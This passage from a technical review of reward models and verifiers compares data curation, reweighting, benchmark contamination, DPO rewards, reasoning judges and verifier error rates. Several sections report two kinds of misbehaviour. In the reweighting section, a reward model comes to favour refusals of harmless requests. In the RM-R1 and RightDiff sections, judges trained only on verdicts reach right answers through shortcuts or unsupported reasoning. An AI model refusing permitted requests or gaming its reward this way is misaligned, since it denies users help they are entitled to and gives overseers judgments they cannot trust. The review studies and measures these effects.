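The benefit of human guidance grew over time. Eight rounds of filtering with human guidance raised the average score from 71.0 to 79.0, while filtering by language models and a reward model without it reached only 74.2. Reversing the labels of rejected pairs and returning them to the training set added another 4.0 points with human guidance but only 0.3 without, presumably because the unguided filter was worse at identifying which labels were wrong.

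These results are all averages over benchmarks that mostly test other things, such as helpfulness and safety. They are good evidence that curation improves reward models, but they don't measure how much of the improvement is in catching subtle errors.

### Training on polished wrong answers

A more direct approach is to train on the kind of mistake the model misses. For *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built 8,504 pairs in which the wrong answer looks better than the right one. In 3,062 of them, the wrong answer was GPT-4's reply to a slightly different question that it had written, and the right answer came from a weaker model or an existing dataset. For the other 5,442, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate flaw, such as a false fact, a missing part or an irrelevant addition. They discarded pairs that two existing judges both got right.

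They first added these pairs to 268,000 ordinary ones, so that the extra pairs were only 3% of the data, and trained an 8B language model on the mix as a judge. It judged 85.0% of 80 handmade test cases correctly, compared with 66.3% for the same model trained on the ordinary pairs alone.

For a scalar reward model, they used FsfairX, which had 43.3% Hard accuracy on RM-Bench. They trained a second reward model on the new pairs and some of FsfairX's original data, then merged the two models' parameters. The RM-Bench scores below come from the benchmark's original 2024 results, and the other scores come from tests by Liu, Zeng and colleagues.

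| Test | FsfairX | After merging with the OffsetBias-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RM-Bench, Normal | 71.3% | 72.2% |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 43.3% | 50.2% |
| PPE Correctness | 61.1% | 64.1% |
| JudgeBench | 59.9% | 63.5% |
| PPE, human preference | 63.1% | 59.2% |
| RMB | 70.2% | 57.8% |

Accuracy rose 6.9 points on Hard but barely changed on Normal, so most of the gain on RM-Bench comes from weaker style bias. The gains of 3 to 4 points on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench suggest that the model also got somewhat better at judging correctness. However, the experiment had no control model merged in the same way without the new pairs, and merging alone can improve a model.

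The last two rows show the drawbacks. The new model scored 12.4 points lower on RMB, which covers 49 kinds of everyday task and has labels mostly from GPT-4. Some of those labels may favour the more polished answer, but a drop that large probably includes some real loss of accuracy. The OffsetBias pairs also work much better when added to other training data than when used alone. A reward model that Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained only on these pairs scored 63.5% on RM-Bench.

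### Reweighting existing pairs

In *Patterning in Practice*, the source of the reweighted 9B model discussed earlier, Wang, Donoway and Murfet changed the training data without adding to it. They calculated a new weight for each training pair as follows.

They first trained the model normally. Then they sampled many slightly altered versions of its parameters that still fitted the training data, and recorded each version's loss on the training pairs and on RM-Bench. If the versions that did well on a given training pair also tended to do well on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, more weight on that pair should improve Hard accuracy. They measured this as

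χᵢⱼ = −Cov(φᵢ, ℓⱼ − L)

where φᵢ is the loss on test group i (Easy, Normal or Hard), ℓⱼ the loss on training pair j, and L the average training loss. A negative value means that more weight on the pair should lower the test loss. The new weight of each pair was

ρⱼ = 1 + α(χ⁺d)ⱼ

Here d = (2, −1, −2) is the desired change in the three losses, an increase on Easy and decreases on Normal and Hard. The pseudo-inverse χ⁺ gives the smallest change in weights that should produce it, and α sets the strength. About 5% of the pairs got a negative weight, so the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs.

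After retraining the 9B model, the researchers used the same weights, without recalculating them, to train three other models:

| Base model | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 67.2 → 65.9 | 41.5 → 57.6 | 71.5 → 68.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 | 77.4 → 76.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.2 → 69.9 | 44.3 → 57.9 | 79.4 → 77.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 → 71.2 | 46.6 → 49.4 | 77.9 → 77.3 |

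On Hard, the 2B model with reweighted data beats the 27B model with the original data by 13 points. On Normal, where style doesn't indicate the right answer, the 27B model is ahead by more than 5 points. Reweighting therefore reduced style bias far more than increasing model size did, but it did not improve error detection.

The results by domain for the 9B model support this. In chat, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%. In code, where the model's Normal accuracy was 52%, close to chance, Hard accuracy stayed at 29%. Outside safety, average Normal accuracy was 62% both before and after. Removing the model's preference for long answers doesn't help it choose the right program if it can't detect the bug.

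The method also made the model worse on safety. The new weights gave less influence to pairs in which a short refusal had lost to a long, helpful answer, and the model became much more likely to prefer refusals of harmless requests. Resetting the weights of 2,112 such pairs undid about two thirds of the damage without reducing the gain on Hard. Fein and colleagues suggest that ordinary curation can overcorrect too, and that this caused the bias against long correct solutions they found in several newer reward models.

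These gains on RM-Bench should be treated with some caution, because the researchers used its questions to calculate the weights. Their main outside check was RewardBench 2, where every model did slightly worse. They had also consulted that benchmark when choosing their settings.

### Does data matter more than size?

Wang, Donoway and Murfet used Skywork's older dataset of about 77,000 pairs, while Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained three of the same base models on their curated data. Putting the two sets of RM-Bench averages together shows the effects of size and data side by side:

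| Base model | Older data | Curated data | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.9% | 76.2% | +11.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.9% | 86.1% | +19.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.1% | 92.8% | +24.7 |

Gemma 2 27B reached only 67.7% with the older data, 8.5 points below a 2B model trained on the new data. On this benchmark, changing the data had a much larger effect than increasing the model's size more than tenfold.

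But the table also shows that the gain from size depends on the data. Going from 2B to 9B added 2.0 points with the older data and 9.9 points with the curated data. Training on the older pairs apparently made little use of the larger model's knowledge. This fits WorldPM's finding that the 72B model learned things from 15 million forum pairs that the 1.5B model didn't.

The gain reflects the quantity of data as well as its quality, because the curated set has more than 300 times as many pairs as the older one. The two teams also trained their models with different settings, so the comparison isn't an entirely fair test of data quality against model size.

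Size still gives an advantage in factual knowledge. The 1.7B Qwen3 model trained on the curated data beats INF-ORM, a 70B model trained on older data, by 78.7% to 75.4% on RM-Bench. But it loses by 65.8% to 74.1% on the Factuality part of RewardBench 2, so millions of well-labelled pairs didn't make up for the small model's gaps in knowledge. The 4B model scores 77.3% on Factuality, which shows that with better data a model can match INF-ORM's score with far fewer than 70 billion parameters.

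### Base models of equal size

Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all trained on the curated Skywork data, have quite different scores:

| Base model | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.8% | 83.4% | 80.0% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.1% | 82.0% | 77.9% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.6% | 75.1% | 73.4% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.6% | 73.9% | 71.1% | 67.2% |

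On RM-Bench, Llama 3.1 8B leads Qwen3 8B by 10.2 points, although the two models have the same size and preference data. The Llama model may have more of the knowledge these tests require, or it may have learned more from these particular preference pairs. Its training data may also have included some of the test questions.

There is reason to suspect leakage. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Nathan Lambert checked the first version of Skywork's older dataset against RewardBench and found matches for 673 of RewardBench's prompts, more than a fifth of the benchmark. Of these, 297 were coding prompts from the collection that RM-Bench also uses. The matches came from data that Llama 3.1 405B had generated from a template with no question in it, so Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained the model on some of these prompts. Llama 3.1 8B, from the same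 family, may well have been trained on them too.

Skywork released a cleaned version of that dataset, which became the starting point for the new one. For the new data, Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched both the prompts and the answers for runs as short as five words and report no real overlap, though such a search can miss a reworded question.

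Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, pointed out that outsiders couldn't check the new data because the team hadn't released it, so Wang tested it indirectly. The 154 knowledge questions in JudgeBench end with an odd instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang removed the instruction and the repeated letters, which don't affect whether an answer is right.

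| Reward model | Original | Without the repeated letters | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40 million pairs | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| Skywork V1, Llama 3.1 8B, version 0.2 | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

The model in the first row is an experimental version whose training data also included the rejected pairs with their labels reversed. Its score dropped by 21 questions, a strong sign that it had learned something specific to this test, so its RM-Bench score of 96.0% is also suspect.

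The standard models look much less likely to have trained on leaked questions. Their scores fell about as much as those of the older model, which had trained on a far smaller dataset, so the changed format may just make the questions a little harder to judge. Llama's lead over Qwen3 grew from 5.2 to 6.5 points. This test gives no reason to think that leaked JudgeBench questions produced the lead, though it can't rule out leakage from RM-Bench.

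RewardBench 2 provides another check because Malik and colleagues built it from human prompts that earlier benchmarks hadn't used. Llama still leads Qwen3 by 5.9 points. Nearly half of that lead comes from precise instruction following, where Llama scores 66.2% and Qwen3 scores 49.1%. The lead is 4.8 points on Factuality and 0.6 points on Math, or one question out of 183. If Llama were really ten points better at finding subtle errors, its lead on new mathematics problems should be larger, so part of its advantage on RM-Bench is probably specific to that benchmark.

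Leakage into Llama's pretraining doesn't explain the pattern well either. If Llama had memorised solutions to the RM-Bench problems, we would expect it to have a clear lead with the older preference data too. But it led Gemma 2 9B by only 1.2 points with that data, compared with 6.7 points after training on the curated data. Something in the new pairs helped Llama more than Gemma. If the team used Llama-based reward models throughout the curation, repeatedly searching for pairs that those models misranked would have concentrated the data on Llama's weaknesses.

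Base models can also pass on lasting differences to reward models that are unrelated to test questions. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma kept some of their base models' differences in values even after training on the same preference data. That result concerns values, but differences in knowledge could persist in the same way.

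Filtering preference pairs will do less to prevent leakage in the future, because test questions can also enter a base model during pretraining. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four recent base models by showing them a few examples from a benchmark. Some of the models wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with their answers. The Skywork comparison used none of these four models.

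On the present evidence, Llama's lead is partly real, since it also appears on new factual questions, but the 10-point gap on RM-Bench exaggerates it. While the training pairs remain private, it is impossible to determine how much of the excess comes from leaked questions and how much from data that happened to suit Llama. This uncertainty matters less for the large gains from curation, because Gemma 2 9B also improved by 19 points, although leaked questions could have inflated its score too.

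## Experiments that change the type of reward model or its reasoning time

The size and data experiments above mostly used scalar reward models, which read an answer once and turn the final hidden state into a number. The same base model can also judge answers by the probabilities it assigns to them or by writing out its reasoning. How much a larger model helps depends on the method.

### Scores from a DPO-trained policy

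Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It makes chosen answers more probable compared with rejected ones, using a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, as the baseline. The trained policy can then double as a reward model, with the implicit reward

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, and β is a constant set in training. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

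The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the reward adds up how much training raised or lowered the probability of each one. In the Schrödinger's cat pair, the words before "superposition" or "entanglement" are identical and contribute equally to both scores, so the difference comes entirely from the changed word and the words after it. A scalar model instead has to retain information about the changed word until the end of the answer. This could make DPO models more sensitive to small errors, but only if training made the policy favor the right word.

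Liu and colleagues compared the two designs on RM-Bench using 13-billion-parameter models from the Tulu 2.5 series. For each of four preference datasets, they tested a scalar classifier and a DPO model trained on that dataset, scoring the DPO model both with and without its reference model.

| Training data | DPO with reference model | Scalar classifier | DPO without reference model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
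| HH-RLHF | 62.1% | 60.1% | 54.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.9% | 56.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 58.8% | 54.1% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 57.5% | 52.2% | 47.8% |

The DPO model beats the classifier by 2 to 5 points on all four datasets, but its accuracy drops by 6 to 14 points without the reference model. The reward is then log π(y | x), which falls with every extra token. If each token lowers it by 0.5, a 40-token answer scores −20 and a 400-token answer scores −200, so one wrong word makes little difference. The reference model also assigns the long answer a low probability, so dividing by that probability removes most of this effect. A pure preference for short answers would gain as much accuracy on Hard as it loses on Easy and average about 50%, which is the mean of the last column.

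DPO's lead probably has little to do with checking reasoning. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports results by domain for the same four DPO models, which score between 49.9% and 52.4% in mathematics and between 50.5% and 54.2% in code. A DPO model also has to run each answer through two networks, so scoring an answer with a 13B DPO model takes about as much computation as scoring it with a 26B classifier.

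### Training a reward model to reason first

A generative reward model usually reads both answers together, so it can compare them line by line. It can also work out its own solution before deciding. Each token it writes requires another pass through the network, so longer reasoning adds computation without adding parameters.

To build RM-R1, Chen, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters in two stages. The models first learned to imitate about 8,700 written judgments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted these judgments. About a quarter of the drafts reached the wrong verdict, so the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the right verdict in those cases and had it write a corrected judgment. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 64,000 preference pairs, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one.

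The prompt tells the model to sort each task into "reasoning" or "chat". For reasoning tasks, it solves the problem itself and then checks the two answers against its solution. For chat, it writes a rubric (a weighted list of criteria) and applies it. A second series skipped the imitation stage because it started from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason on 800,000 examples. The RM-Bench results are:

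| Starting model | Parameters | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Normal | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 7 billion | 66.6 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 71.7 | 59.7 |
| | 14 billion | 75.6 | 75.4 | 60.6 | 77.5 | 68.8 |
| | 32 billion | 75.3 | 80.2 | 66.8 | 80.5 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 64.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 | 73.1 | 68.1 |
| | 14 billion | 71.8 | 90.5 | 69.5 | 83.6 | 74.4 |
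| | 32 billion | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 85.4 | 76.7 |

Size helps these models a lot. In the Instruct series, each doubling in size added 6.0 points in mathematics and 5.6 in code. WorldPM's scalar models, which also started from Qwen2.5, gained only 0.5 and 2.4 points per doubling when trained on 100,000 ordinary pairs. The two experiments used different data and scored RM-Bench differently, so the comparison is rough. But a larger gain for these models makes sense, because a judge that solves the problem first can use all of a larger model's problem-solving ability.

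Changing the starting model had a larger effect than changing its size. At 7 billion parameters, the DeepSeek-distilled model beats the Instruct model by 16.9 points in mathematics, more than the Instruct series gains by growing to 32 billion. In chat, where the errors are false facts, the distilled models score slightly lower at every size, so practice in reasoning evidently doesn't supply missing facts.

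A comparison at 32 billion parameters isolates the effect of reasoning. Chen, Li and colleagues trained the Instruct model on the full data to give its verdict directly, and it scored 75.4% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.1% for RM-R1. That 3.7-point difference is slightly more than the Instruct series gained when it grew from 14 to 32 billion parameters.

Cleaner data may explain some of RM-R1's lead over older scalar models. Chen, Li and colleagues found that in one source within Skywork's older preference dataset, every rejected answer contained a stray formatting marker that the chosen answers lacked. That source made up about 30% of the data and was mostly mathematics and code. A reward model could rank all those pairs correctly by looking for the marker, without learning anything about bugs or derivations. The RM-R1 team removed the source, but scalar models trained on the whole dataset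 may have done poorly on code partly because of the marker.

### A trend fitted to three sizes

Chen, Li and colleagues also claim that larger models gain more from this training. They calculated each Instruct model's relative improvement over its untrained version, averaged over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. The three gains rose roughly linearly with model size, so they extended the line to 3 and 72 billion parameters and concluded that the results "strongly support a scaling law".

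Three points are too few for that. If the gains were unrelated to size, they would still increase with size one time in six. A straight line has two parameters, which leaves only one degree of freedom for checking the fit. Even a correlation of 0.99 between size and gain would have a p-value of 0.09.

The extension to 72 billion parameters is weaker still. If each measured gain has an error of σ, the standard error of the fitted line at a size x₀ is

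σ √(1/3 + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where the xᵢ are the three sizes and x̄ is their mean. At 72 billion, this is 1.6σ if size is measured in doublings and 3.0σ if it is measured in parameters. Both figures assume that the trend really is straight and stays straight.

Such an assumption fails badly for the team's other series. Averaged over the same three benchmarks, the DeepSeek-distilled models scored 69.2%, 79.6% and 81.5%. Assuming a constant gain per doubling, the first two scores would have predicted 92% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 81.5%. These are final scores, not gains from training, so they don't refute the claim about the Instruct models, but they are a good reason not to extrapolate that trend beyond the sizes tested.

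There is better evidence that generative judges keep improving with size beyond 32 billion parameters. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues list scores for J1, another series of judges trained by reinforcement learning to reason before judging. From the 8B model to the 70B model, scores rise from 73.4% to 82.7% on RM-Bench and from 59.2% to 72.9% on PPE Correctness. The gain on PPE Correctness is 4.4 points per doubling of model size, about twice what WorldPM's scalar models gained on that test's knowledge questions. These scores show that larger judges are better after training, but not that training improves them more.

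### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

RM-R1's reward depends only on the verdict, so a judge can earn it with bad reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the judge's verdict matches the label, but one of its reasons is doubtful. The judge rejects a list of sickle-cell symptoms partly because it includes vision loss, which the judge calls untypical. But vision loss is a known complication of the disease, which can damage the retina.

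Several teams have tried to improve the reasoning itself. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to write a rubric for each pair of answers and used a second model as the judge. To make the training rubrics, a 235-billion-parameter teacher model analysed the chosen and rejected answers separately, quoting evidence from each, then wrote a short rubric based on their differences. The researchers kept a rubric only if judging by it gave the correct label.

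The rubric writer was trained on just 3,000 examples, and the judge, Qwen3 8B, was left unchanged. The judge scored 74.7% on RM-Bench without a rubric, 75.0% with rubrics from a writer trained without the contrast step, and 86.1% with the full method. Replacing both 8B models with 14B ones raised the score by only 0.5 points more. An 11-point gain from 3,000 examples should be checked independently, especially for whether the order of the answers could give away the label, since the training formula lists the chosen answer first.

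The paper's example of success also raises doubts about what the rubrics detect. The task is to summarise a company's website, and the wrong answer is long, heavily formatted and cut off mid-sentence. The rubric requires a complete summary without unrequested headings, so the judge correctly picks the short answer. But RM-Bench's chat pairs are supposed to test whether a reward model detects factual errors, and neither requirement concerns a fact about the company.

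Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, measured this problem directly. Their judge lists the differences between two answers, marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into a rubric, and then decides. During reinforcement learning, the reward is

R = R_out × R_align

R_out is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. R_align measures how well the differences and criteria the judge states match reference evidence that a larger model prepared in advance. Each statement can match only one piece of evidence, and statements beyond a fixed number don't count, so the judge can't raise its score with vague remarks or long lists.

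| Training of Qwen3 8B | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdict without matching evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% |
| Then reward for the verdict alone | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% |
| Then verdict and evidence rewards added | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2% |
| Then verdict and evidence rewards multiplied | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% |

Rewarding the judge only for its verdict raised its score on the easier benchmark but lowered it on RM-Bench. It also nearly doubled the share of correct verdicts that lacked the right evidence. Apparently the judge learned shortcuts that work on most pairs but fail when the errors are subtle. Another language model chose which evidence counted as right, so some of these verdicts may have had good reasons that weren't on its list.

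*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, which shares several authors with RightDiff, supervises each step of the judgment. During training, a separate 4B model, the probe, is given the two answers and a single criterion, and decides which answer is better on it or calls a tie. Part of the judge's reward comes from agreeing with the probe on each criterion. Since the probe isn't shown the judge's overall verdict, a judge that rates the answer it chose overall as better on every criterion loses reward wherever the probe disagrees.

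On preference data with written human feedback, rewarding only the verdict raised verdict accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered the accuracy of individual judgments from 58.6% to 54.3%. The full method reached 76.7% and 65.8%, respectively. On RM-Bench, its 4B judge scored only 0.8 points higher than one rewarded for the verdict alone (74.0% against 73.2%), which could be due to chance. Replacing the 4B probe with an 8B one left the 74.0% score unchanged, and using an untrained 32B probe lowered it by half a point. Probe size seems to matter little, though these differences are too small to be sure.

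The two papers' results differ on whether verdict-only rewards lower RM-Bench scores. In the second paper, these rewards raised the 4B judge's score by 1.1 points over imitation alone, and in RM-R1 they came with a 2.8-point rise at 32 billion parameters. The drop in RightDiff is 1.7 points in what appears to be a single training run. The rise in unsupported verdicts is a more reliable finding because it is much larger and appears in both papers' tests of the reasoning.

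Better reasoning hasn't made these judges more accurate than the best scalar models of the same size. With 4 and 8 billion parameters, RightDiff scores 74.1% and 76.1% on RM-Bench, while Skywork-Reward-V2's scalar models, built on Qwen3 models of the same sizes, score 81.6% and 82.6%. RightDiff claims to surpass all open reward models, but its comparison omits these Skywork models. However, the Skywork models were trained on far more data, 26 million pairs compared with about 55,000 examples for RightDiff.

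CDRRM beats the 8B Skywork model by 86.1% to 82.6%, but almost all of the advantage is on Hard (81.1% against 70.1%). On Normal, the two are about a point apart. The rubrics seem mainly to protect the judge from style bias.

### Inference compute against parameters

To compare longer reasoning with larger models, it helps to put both in terms of arithmetic. A network with N parameters does roughly 2N operations for each token it reads or writes. If a judge reads L tokens and then writes k separate judgments of T tokens each, the total is about

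C = 2N(L + kT)

A scalar model generates no tokens, so T is zero. A 70B scalar model that reads 1,000 tokens does about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, and so does an 8B judge that reads the same text and generates 8,000 tokens. In practice the judge takes longer because it generates its tokens one at a time.

Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments reduces careless mistakes but makes errors from consistent misconceptions more likely. If a judge is right 60% of the time on a pair and its attempts are independent, a majority of nine is right 73% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time. A judge with a misconception, such as that Schrödinger's cat illustrates entanglement, will usually vote for the wrong answer, as in the second case.

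*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model built on Gemma 2 27B and designed around repeated sampling. The model writes its own principles for judging a set of answers, critiques the answers, and gives each a score from 1 to 10. It repeats this up to 32 times, shuffling the answers, and adds up each answer's scores. The sum has a much finer scale than a single score, so it produces fewer ties. A separate scalar model, the meta reward model, can filter out poor critiques before the scores are added.

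Liu, Wang and colleagues applied the same training method to larger models and compared the sampled 27B model with models of up to 671 billion parameters. They report that taking more samples improved results more than adding parameters did. The comparison probably favours sampling. The 671B model is presumably DeepSeek-V3, which uses about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. If so, 32 judgments from a 27B model would take over 20 times as much arithmetic as one judgment of the same length from the larger model.

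The result also concerns general preferences more than subtle errors. On PPE Correctness, DeepSeek-GRM scores 60.4%, or 63.2% with the meta reward model. A 27B scalar baseline that the same team trained with the Bradley–Terry loss scores 66.7%. The scalar model does worse on RewardBench and RMB, so DeepSeek-GRM has the higher overall score.

The J1 judges give a more direct comparison on the same test, and adding parameters helped them much more than voting did. Taking the majority of 32 judgments raised the 8B model's score from 59.2% to 61.9%, while a single judgment from the 70B model scored 72.9%. If all judgments are the same length, the 8B model's 32 votes take more than three times as much computation as the 70B model's single judgment. Voting raised the 70B model's score even less, to 73.7%.

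Thinking longer within one judgment looks more useful. Chen, Li and colleagues limited a 14B version of RM-R1 to between 512 and 8,192 tokens and found that average accuracy rose with the limit. But they applied the same limit during training, so the models with higher limits had also learned from longer reasoning.

### What o3-mini gains from more effort

OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, lets users set its reasoning effort. Higher effort makes the reasoning longer without changing the weights. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that it averaged 74.8% on JudgeBench with low effort, 81.9% with medium and 86.2% with high. The table shows these results alongside the gain from size in their scalar Qwen3 models and the scores of their scalar Llama model.

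| Questions | o3-mini, low to high effort | Qwen3 scalar, 0.6 to 8 billion | Llama 3.1 8B scalar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge (154) | 63.0 → 67.5 | 62.3 → 70.1 | 76.6 |
| Reasoning (98) | 69.4 → 89.8 | 66.3 → 67.3 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics (56) | 83.4 → 87.5 | 82.1 → 82.1 | 89.3 |
| Coding (42) | 83.3 → 100 | 59.5 → 73.8 | 78.6 |

Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort improved its score on reasoning questions by 20 points, while making the scalar models thirteen times larger improved theirs by one point. On knowledge questions, the increase in size helped more, although both gains are small enough to be partly luck. Both changes improved coding scores. These results are roughly what one would expect if parameters mostly store facts and written reasoning mostly helps with problems that take several steps. OpenAI hasn't published o3-mini's size, so the gain from effort can't be converted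 into an equivalent number of parameters.

The small scalar Llama model beats o3-mini at high effort by 9 points on knowledge, where it also beats DeepSeek-R1 (59.1%) and OpenAI's o1-preview (66.2%). It is also slightly ahead in mathematics. But it trails o3-mini by 14 points on reasoning and 21 on coding, and DeepSeek-R1 also clearly beats it on both.

The overall ranking depends on how the categories are weighted. The published averages count all four equally, although there are nearly four times as many knowledge questions as coding questions. If every question counts equally, the Llama model gets 78.6%, ahead of o3-mini at medium effort (76.6%) and close to o3-mini at high effort (80.9%). However, JudgeBench normally tests language-model judges in both answer orders, so o3-mini is less likely than a scalar model to pass by luck.

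The exact scores also depend on the set-up. The same results include another entry for o3-mini, with no effort setting given, at 70.3%, which is lower than its score at any of the three settings.

The advantage of scalar reward models on knowledge questions has since shrunk or disappeared. *JudgeProfile* (2026) gives two JudgeBench scores for each of seven newer judges, and the scores are consistent with testing on the 154 knowledge questions. Using each judge's lower score, five of the seven beat the Llama model's 76.6%, scoring 77.3% to 87.0%. Four of those five have only 27 to 31 billion parameters.

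## Experiments that change who made the error and how well it is hidden

In most of the experiments so far, the wrong answers stayed the same while the reward model changed. In RM-Bench, for example, nearly all of them came from GPT-4o. But how hard an error is to catch also depends on which model made it. A weak model that gets a geometry problem wrong may contradict itself or multiply incorrectly, and a checker can notice either mistake without following the geometry. A strong model is more likely to overlook one case and reason correctly from there, so the checker has to notice the missing case.

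Most research on this question uses verifiers, which judge whether a single solution, or a step in it, is correct. Verifiers are usually ordinary language models following a prompt, so the results apply only partly to trained reward models.

### Two rates instead of one accuracy

A verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Overall accuracy mixes the two in proportions that depend on the test:

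accuracy = q × TPR + (1 − q) × TNR

where q is the share of answers that are correct.

A model that misses most errors can still have high accuracy if most of the steps it judges are correct. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 1,860 steps from mathematical solutions, of which experts had marked 1,080 correct and 780 wrong. The model accepted 98.4% of the correct steps but rejected only 10.1% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 61%. If 90% of the steps had been correct, the same rates would have given an accuracy of 90%, even though the model would still have missed nine in ten errors.

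The opposite problem arises when correct answers are rare. A verifier can then get high accuracy by rejecting everything, as Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. If 5% of attempts at a research problem are valid, a verifier that rejects them all is 95% accurate but finds none of the valid ones.

Balanced accuracy, the mean of TPR and TNR, avoids both problems. It also has a simple connection to pairwise accuracy. Suppose that a verifier gives each accepted answer a score of 1 and each rejected answer a score of 0, and that a coin flip settles ties. If d is the right answer's score minus the wrong one's, then

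pairwise accuracy = (1 + average d) / 2 = (1 + TPR − (1 − TNR)) / 2 = (TPR + TNR) / 2

So balanced accuracy is the pairwise accuracy one would get from the verdicts alone, with chance at 50%. Llama 3.3 70B gets 54.3%.

### Fifteen models checking one another

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 14 open language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o check one another's work. Each model was both a generator, writing 64 solutions to every problem, and a verifier. There were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 problems that required reasoning about text. The verifiers saw a problem and one solution, without the known answer, and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

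Strong generators mostly fail on hard problems, so a simple comparison between generators would mix the effects of problem difficulty and error subtlety. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured TNR only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, using one wrong solution per generator for each problem.

In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. In all three subjects, nearly all the verifiers rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions (TNR) when the generator was stronger. The share of correct solutions they accepted (TPR) rose slightly with generator strength and was mostly above 70%.

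Suppose that half of a generator's answers are correct and the verifier accepts 95% of those. With a TNR of 68%, about 75% of the answers it accepts are correct. If the TNR drops to 17%, only about 53% are correct, barely more than the 50% without a verifier.

Faulty labels could produce part of this pattern. A strong generator makes few real errors, so correct answers that the grading software wrongly rejects would make up a larger share of its recorded errors. But if Qwen2.5-72B accepted 95% of these correct answers and caught real errors at its usual 68%, about four fifths of Qwen3-32B's recorded errors would have to be correct answers to lower the detection rate to 17%. That seems very unlikely, since the researchers rechecked rejected answers with several other programs and two language models.

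The researchers' explanation for the drop in TNR is that strong generators make fewer surface errors. They had another language model check 98,782 wrong solutions for self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. These errors became steadily less common as the generators got stronger. In the solutions the researchers read closely, strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then build a consistent argument on it. These findings fit the drop in TNR, but the researchers didn't test the effect directly by adding surface errors to solutions or removing them.

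On harder problems, verifiers rejected more correct solutions, but their TNR showed no clear trend. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so when their own solution is wrong, they reject a correct one. On hard problems, GPT-4o made this kind of mistake in 39.1% of its false rejections.

### When a stronger verifier adds little

Averaged over all problems, verifiers that solved more problems were also better at checking solutions. The relationship was strongest on problems of medium difficulty, which the 15 models solved 40% to 50% of the time on average. It nearly disappeared on hard mathematics problems. In one group of these problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both checked solutions with a balanced accuracy of about 70%.

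A verifier that can solve a problem may still miss a subtle flaw in someone else's solution. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their balanced accuracy in checking solutions to them differed by about ten points.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much each verifier helped by comparing the share of correct answers among those it accepted with the share among all answers. GPT-4o usually helped more than Qwen2.5-7B, but its lead shrank on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and with strong generators. Neither verifier helped much in those cases, so the smaller gap doesn't make Qwen2.5-7B a good substitute. Easy problems left little room for improvement, and both verifiers accepted most of the wrong answers from strong generators.

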